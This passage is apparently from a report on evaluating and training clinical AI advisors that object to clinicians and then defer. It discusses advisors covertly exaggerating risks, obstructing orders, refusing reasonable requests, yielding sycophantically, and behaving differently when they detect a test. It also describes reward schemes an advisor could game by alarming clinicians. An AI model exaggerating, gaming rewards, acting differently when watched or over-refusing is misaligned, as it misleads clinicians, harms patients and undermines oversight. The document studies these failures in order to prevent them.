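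Covert steering is the hardest fault to detect because each sentence can look acceptable. Testers can check for it by giving the same facts to a fresh copy of the model, with no clinician to persuade, and asking for a probability. If the fresh copy gives 40% but the advisor gives clinicians 80%, the advisor is exaggerating. Testers should repeat the comparison over many cases, since a model's estimates vary a little from one run to the next. They should also test whether the advisor steers through the order form, for example by letting it fill in a default volume and then comparing the final order with what the clinician entered.

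Testers often use another language model as the judge because there are too many conversations for people to read. This can work for simple tasks. The judge that Ping and colleagues used to detect agreement with a false claim matched human labels closely (a kappa of 0.866). Using a model to detect missing warnings is much riskier. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reports that in *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, a language-model judge found no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that a physician rated harmful. Such a judge could give a high score to an advisor that is polite but doesn't warn that a patient is getting too little fluid.

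Model judges can also be overconfident when a case is unclear. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians declined to score answers more often as the questions got harder, while the two language models that agreed most closely with physicians never declined. People should therefore score every case in the "neither" row and a sample of the rest.

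### What simulated conversations miss

When a test uses a scripted clinician, the advisor gets no answer if it asks about something outside the script, such as whether the patient has gained weight, so the test can't reward a good question. A physician playing the part could answer, but only from the facts in the written case. Simulations also rarely show what happens to an objection on a busy shift.

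In a silent trial, the advisor runs on current patients, but the people treating them can't see its output. The hospital learns how often the advisor would disagree with clinicians when working from real notes, with their gaps and misspellings. It can also test the advisor's estimates. For example, if the advisor gives each of 200 patients a 40% chance of needing more fluid, and its estimates are accurate, reviewers should later find that about 80 of them did. The trial can't show how a clinician would have responded to the advice or whether the advisor would then have given way. The hospital must also decide in advance who steps in if the hidden output reveals an immediate danger.

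A hospital group could measure the effect on clinicians and patients by randomly assigning some clinics an advisor that objects once and others an advisor that also asks for the deciding fact. Reviewers would count how many wrong plans each version corrected and how many right plans it spoiled, which are the quantities q and r in the rule for speaking. Randomising whole clinics prevents clinicians from learning habits with one version and using them with the other. Detecting rare harms would require a very large trial or longer monitoring.

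Reviews of real use can reveal faults that average accuracy hides. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. The software's guidance on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of the records, but it made an actively harmful recommendation in 115. Clinicians' final notes included 67 of those recommendations (58%). In 118 other records, a risk present in the clinician's first notes was fully removed in the final version. The review covers what clinicians wrote, so it doesn't show how many patients received the harmful treatment.

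A review of overrides should include cases where the advisor held its view, cases where it changed its view, and cases where it never objected. Without the last group, reviewers would miss cases where the advisor should have warned the clinician but didn't. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, and for those where the system is wrong. Where possible, a second clinician should also examine the patient, without knowing whether the first clinician or the advisor proposed each plan.

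### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested from cues such as a patient called Jane Doe, a case that reads like an exam question or a physician who gives no reason for disagreeing. It might then defend its answer firmly in the test but yield on the ward, where the same physician asks for help all day. It might also yield in the test but stand firm on the ward, if it responds as if the test were about obedience.

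Shapira and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They told models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. A user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both conditions, which suggests that the models were not just trying to please the reader. But both conditions looked like tests, because the researchers told the models that their score depended on factual accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show how the models behave when they believe a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

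Testers can make cases more realistic by using real records with identifying details removed but typing errors and irrelevant notes left in. They can also run the same case with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the announcement changes how often the advisor gives way, its behaviour depends on whether it detects a test. An unchanged rate is harder to interpret, because the advisor may have detected a test in both versions. Testers can also check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can detect a test without writing that down.

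The best check is to compare how the advisor responds to disagreement in tests and in similar real cases. If it maintains correct advice in 90% of simulated cases but only 60% of matching real ones, the hospital should assume the 60% rate when planning, even if no one can prove that the model detected the test.

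## How could an advisor be trained to disagree and then defer?

An AI advisor needs to learn two separate behaviors, keeping its stated view until it gets a reason to change it and leaving the decision to the clinician. Researchers have published several ways to make models keep their views, and tested them mostly on trivia or exam questions. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to do both in a setting where clinicians have the final say.

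A hospital can secure part of the deference without training by giving the advisor no permission to hold, change or delay orders. The advisor then can't obstruct them, whatever it has learned. But it could still exaggerate a risk or repeat a warning until the clinician gives in, so training has to address both.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

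Accepting a decision and agreeing with it tend to merge in training because each answer gets a single score. A rater may prefer "You're right, 700 millilitres is fine" to "The order stands, but I would still give more" because it accepts the decision more graciously. Training then also rewards the advisor for changing its view.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken clinicians 30% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^β, where β measures how strongly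 training favors high-reward answers. Agreement rises to 39% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5.

The researchers also used publicly available reward models to score answers to general factual questions. Each question came with a user's mistaken belief, and they compared 64 answers that agreed with it to 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

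They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement, but don't test it. The trainer must also know which beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would punish the advisor for accepting a sound correction. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer. If so, a hospital should not train its advisor on ratings from clinicians it has just contradicted.

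### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. The trainer supplies pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to minimise

−log σ(k·[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability before training, k is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

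The two answers in each pair used to train an advisor should differ in only one behaviour. In these invented pairs, the advisor has already warned that 700 millilitres may be too little.

| What the clinician does | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the order | "The order stands. I still put the risk at 40%." | "The order stands. I now put the risk at 10%." |
| Reports weight gain and crackles in the lungs | "The order stands. I now put the risk at 10%." | "The order stands. I still put the risk at 40%." |
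| Repeats the order | "The order stands. I still put the risk at 40%." | "The order is on hold. I still put the risk at 40%." |

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *TD-DPO* for keeping the differences within each training pair small. They used language models to produce 912 pairs of therapists' replies to autistic children who had given a wrong or evasive answer. The replies in each pair differed as little as possible, and training put extra weight on the words that differed. A human expert judged that three small models avoided sycophancy in about 33% of test replies before this training, 83% after ordinary DPO and 91% after the weighted version. The child has no authority over the therapist, so the experiment doesn't test deference to a decision.

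The pairs also have to teach the model to accept good corrections. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models argue about trivia questions and scored each reply by how many right answers followed from it. They trained some models only to resist persuasion, some only to accept it, and some on an equal mix of the two. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B performed after each kind of training when another speaker tried to change its answer.

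| Training | Kept a right answer | Adopted a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Equal mix | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

In a smaller model trained on the mix, the decision to switch depended on how probable the model found each answer, not on how confident the other speaker sounded. An advisor should likewise decide by how probable it finds each answer, even when a physician mentions her rank. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) similarly uses 1,000 trivia pairs in which the user's belief is right half the time, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree every time.

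But balanced data doesn't always work. Ma and colleagues trained four small models on general-knowledge, fact-checking and mathematical questions. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure, it gave in 33 percentage points less often on the fact-checking questions, but it corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when shown good evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Training only to resist made Qwen3-8B, which had given in least before training, give in more on all four datasets. A developer should therefore measure how often a model gives in before training it to resist pressure.

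### Training against sycophancy on medical questions

Two studies have trained models to resist false medical claims. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen and colleagues used 300 requests that made no sense, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. They fine-tuned two models on examples of clear refusals. Refusal rates for similar requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training data, rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama3-8B.

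But the trained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests, respectively. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. In a hospital, an advisor that refused a quarter or more of reasonable requests would be a nuisance at best. Refusal is also the wrong behavior to train for treatment disagreements.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, trained two small models on conversations in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a correct medical answer through three rounds of pressure. The pressure was repeated doubt, a senior doctor's disagreement, a plausible but wrong argument, or a claim that the wrong answer was safer. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 98.45% of its correct answers by the third round. Instructions to rely on evidence reduced this to 92.00%, and training reduced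 it to 0.16%. The pressured conversations were essential to this improvement, since the model still abandoned about 94% when trained only on DeepSeek-R1's initial answers.

Xiao and colleagues' trained model was less likely to correct its wrong answers when given valid evidence against them. It corrected 59.7%, compared with 78.4% for a model trained with Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced method. Xiao and colleagues' model still had the better overall score (90.0% against 68.4%), largely because its initial answers were right on about three-quarters of the questions. If half its initial answers were wrong, the same rates would give it roughly 80% and the balanced model 70%. It may therefore still be the more accurate advisor, but when it is wrong and a clinician reports decisive evidence such as crackles, it would fail to correct its answer in about two of every five cases.

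Consistency training, a narrower method, teaches a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested this outside medicine. A hospital could use it to keep remarks such as "I'm the attending physician" from changing the model's answer, as long as the training never treats a new finding as irrelevant. The method would preserve any mistake in the answer the model gave without the cue.

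Developers can also intervene while a model is running, without retraining it. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity only when a detector, or gate, indicates that user pressure is shifting its answer. On questions about patients' records, the adjusted model resisted pressure about as well as models with more than 100 billion parameters. Results outside medicine are less encouraging. In *Room to Reconsider*, an adjustment that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers also cut its rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Adding a gate improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, although a gate that always correctly detected whether the model was right would have improved it by 6.9.

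### Training on written principles

In constitutional AI, a developer writes principles and has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them. The developer trains the model on the revised answers, then has a model use the same principles to choose the better answer in each pair of new answers. These choices replace some of the human ratings otherwise used in training.

For an advisor, one principle might be "Change your estimate only for a new fact or a better argument", and another "Never delay or alter an order that is within the clinician's scope of practice." The judging model can check each principle separately, so an answer that accepts the order but drops the warning no longer gets full marks for being agreeable. The research proposal *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes training of this kind, with principles devoted entirely to keeping a model open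 to human correction. There seems to be no published trial with clinicians. If the judging model overlooks missing warnings, as the one in IatroBench often did, the advisor would learn to leave them out.

### Reinforcement learning with simulated clinicians

An advisor could practise whole disagreements with simulated clinicians. The closest medical precedent, *ResidencyRL* (2026), trained Gemini 3.5 Flash with simulated patients. The model took histories, suggested diagnoses, planned treatment and wrote notes in conversations of up to 60 patient turns. Training ran each case several times and reinforced the conversations that scored above the average for that case. History-taking, the model's weakest skill at first, improved fastest, mostly in the first 75 training steps. Putting good examples in the model's instructions did not work as well as this training.

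Some other parts of such training also exist. *SimClinician* (2025), a test bed rather than a training method, simulates a clinician who confirms, overrides or defers mental health diagnoses, with adjustable thresholds, a tendency to override and random noise. Outside medicine, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) trains models with reinforcement learning to use a partner's helpful suggestions and discard wrong ones.

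The simulated clinicians have to be right in some cases and wrong in others, or the advisor will learn either to always give in or to always hold its position. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found, in simulations based on published hospital cases, that a clinician's reasoning sometimes improved a model's advice and sometimes made it worse. The way the clinicians argue also shouldn't reveal whether they are right. If only the mistaken clinicians mention their rank, the advisor may learn to treat rank as a sign of error. Some of the correct clinicians should therefore be pompous too, and other clinicians should cite true findings that are irrelevant to the decision.

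Choosing the reward is harder. If the advisor earns points whenever the clinician ends up with the right plan, it can earn more by exaggerating to clinicians who are wrong. A better reward would score its stated probability against the answer the trainer knows, whether or not the clinician agrees. One such score is the squared error. Suppose 40% of patients like the woman in the sepsis case need more fluid:

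- Reporting 40% gives an average error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.
- Reporting 80% to alarm the clinician gives 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.40.
- Reporting 10% to please her gives 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.33.

The advisor scores highest when it reports its honest estimate. The trainer could add a reward for mentioning the fact that would settle the question, and a penalty for changing the clinician's order that is larger than anything the advisor could gain by changing it.

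### Real overrides as training data

Hospitals already have records of clinicians rejecting advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), by Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the clinical AI company Altitude, proposes treating each override as a preference pair, in which the clinician's action is preferred to the software's recommendation. Changing a recommendation is more informative than rejecting it, because an order for 700 millilitres instead of 2.1 litres shows the direction and size of the disagreement. The paper describes a framework but reports no test results.

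Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types by cause. The table applies these types to the fluid decision and adds fatigue and fear of blame, which have no category of their own in the framework.

| Why the clinician gave less fluid | What the advisor should learn |
|---|---|
| Context: she saw a dialysis catheter that the record omitted | To ask about dialysis |
| Judgement: she weighed the same facts differently | Perhaps to recommend less |
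| Workflow: no nurse was free to watch a rapid infusion | Nothing about the right volume |
| Protocol: the hospital limits the first infusion | The hospital's limit |
| Capability: she had never treated shock in heart failure | To offer more help with the same advice |
| Fatigue: she closed the message unread | Nothing about the right volume |
| Fear of blame: she worried about a lawsuit if the lungs filled | Nothing about the right volume |

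A log may look the same in all seven cases, so the software has to infer the cause from the clinician's history, colleagues' choices and any reason she recorded. If it infers the wrong cause, it may stop giving good advice that clinicians find hard to follow. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias".

A model trained to predict overrides can make the same mistake. Suppose 30 of 100 warnings on busy night shifts are sound, and tired clinicians override 25 of the sound warnings and 65 of the 70 unsound ones. The chance of an override is 83% for a sound warning and 93% for an unsound one. Software that hides any warning with a predicted chance of override above 80% would hide all 100. The mistake would also be hard to discover, because clinicians can't respond to a warning that never appears. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally showing recommendations the model has learned to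 withhold, and tracking which ones have disappeared.

Singh and colleagues' main remedy for suppression bias is to give more weight to clinicians they estimate to be more capable in the relevant field. But they estimate capability partly by how well the model predicts a clinician's choices. A nurse like Adam Hart, who contradicts the software because he has looked under the patient's collarbone, could get a low score and have his overrides count for less. Skilled clinicians may also share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and propose checking the trained model against patient outcomes.

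### The outcome nobody observes

Patients' outcomes only partly show whether an override was right, because the log records what happened under the treatment given but not what would have happened under the alternative. If the clinician gives 700 millilitres and the woman recovers, nobody observes what 2.1 litres would have done. If she dies, the larger volume might have saved her or killed her sooner.

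Comparing her with other patients can mislead because clinicians choose who gets less fluid. In this invented log, 100 patients got each volume, and clinicians mostly gave less to those whose heart failure was getting worse.

| Heart failure | Deaths after the full volume | Deaths after the smaller volume |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 8 of 80 (10%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Getting worse | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
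| All patients | 16 of 100 (16%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

An advisor trained on the totals would learn that overriding is dangerous, even though the smaller volume did better among the patients who were getting worse. Statistical methods can correct for this by comparing similar patients, but only if the record shows how the patients differed. If clinicians heard crackles but didn't write them down, the software can't separate the two groups.

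Singh and colleagues prefer to learn from chronic disease, where the same clinician makes many similar decisions and results arrive over months. This approach helps with blood pressure drugs but not much with septic shock. For the fluid decision, a randomised trial among patients for whom either volume is reasonable would give much better evidence. Where a trial isn't possible, blinded specialists' judgements of a sample of overrides would be better training labels than the overrides themselves.

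### Collecting overrides without monitoring clinicians

Singh and colleagues' design would give each clinician a changing capability score for each field of medicine and show supervisors, on a dashboard, who has gaps. The company presents this as staff development. The dashboard could also supply override counts for annual reviews, and it would probably conflict with the proposed federal ban on sharing identifiable override data.

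Monitoring would also distort the data the advisor learns from. A clinician who expects her manager to see every override may, out of fear, accept advice she doubts or record whichever reason is easiest to defend.

Exact times can identify people even after their names are removed. The hospital could keep only the month, combine small departments, and record a broad level of experience instead of an individual score. This loses some detail, but the remaining data may be enough to show that new staff need help with a particular treatment.

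Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change the trained model, which makes it hard to tell from the model whether that record was in the training data. *PrivMedChat* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback for medical conversations. To protect clinicians, the limit would have to cover all of a clinician's overrides together, because there may be thousands of them. Even then, a manager with access to the original log could still see the overrides.

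To encourage clinicians to record honest reasons for overrides, the hospital needs to separate safety review from discipline. A safety team, or an outside body, could hold the identifiable log and give managers only totals and descriptions of faulty alerts. If a reviewer found a clinician whose overrides kept harming patients, a rule that kept this evidence secret would be difficult to defend to the next patient harmed. The hospital could instead let the reviewer refer specified kinds of serious harm to peer review, which would ignore the clinician's override rate. Staff should know beforehand which kinds of harm qualify. No published study seems to have tested whether this separation makes clinicians' recorded reasons more honest.

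### New hospitals, professions and laws

Training can carry over to new subjects, but it works less well there. Xiao and colleagues tested models trained on medical questions against general misinformation. The models kept 63% to 86% of their correct beliefs, depending on the question set, compared with 25% to 50% without the training. On medical questions like those used in training, the trained models' results were near-perfect.

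Ping and colleagues found that, compared with a layperson's challenge, the odds of yielding were 2.62 times as high for a physician's challenge but only 1.23 times as high for a nurse's. An advisor trained only with simulated physicians might learn not to yield to their rank but still treat nurses differently. The trainer should give simulated clinicians of each profession the same facts and arguments. The advisor should give them all the same medical estimate, but its answer about who may place the order should depend on each clinician's scope of practice.

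Local rules mostly belong in the instructions the hospital gives the advisor at deployment. These rules cover matters such as whom to call when a clinician doesn't answer, whether a nurse may start fluids under a protocol, and what state law requires. A hospital can read and correct a page of instructions on the day a rule changes, but it can't easily find or remove a rule that a model learned in training. Singh and colleagues similarly treat an override caused by a protocol as information about the setting, not as a medical preference. They also warn that a model's training can go out of date when payment contracts change, because in their framework the contract can affect which action counts as best.

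Instructions are a weaker way to instil these habits. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to rely on evidence barely helped under pressure, and in *Room to Reconsider* an instruction not to change answers without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B when its replies were short. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) found that a carefully designed prompt made models that read medical images yield substantially less, but failures remained when the pressure seemed to come from an expert. Stronger models may respond better to instructions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o went from complying with every nonsensical drug request to correctly rejecting 94% once the prompt allowed refusal and reminded them to recall the facts.

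The advisor should therefore learn in training how to follow local rules without memorizing any one hospital's. In one simulated hospital, a nurse could start fluids under a protocol, while in another the nurse would need a physician's order. The trainer would reward the advisor for applying whichever rule it had been given, and then test it with a rule it had never seen.
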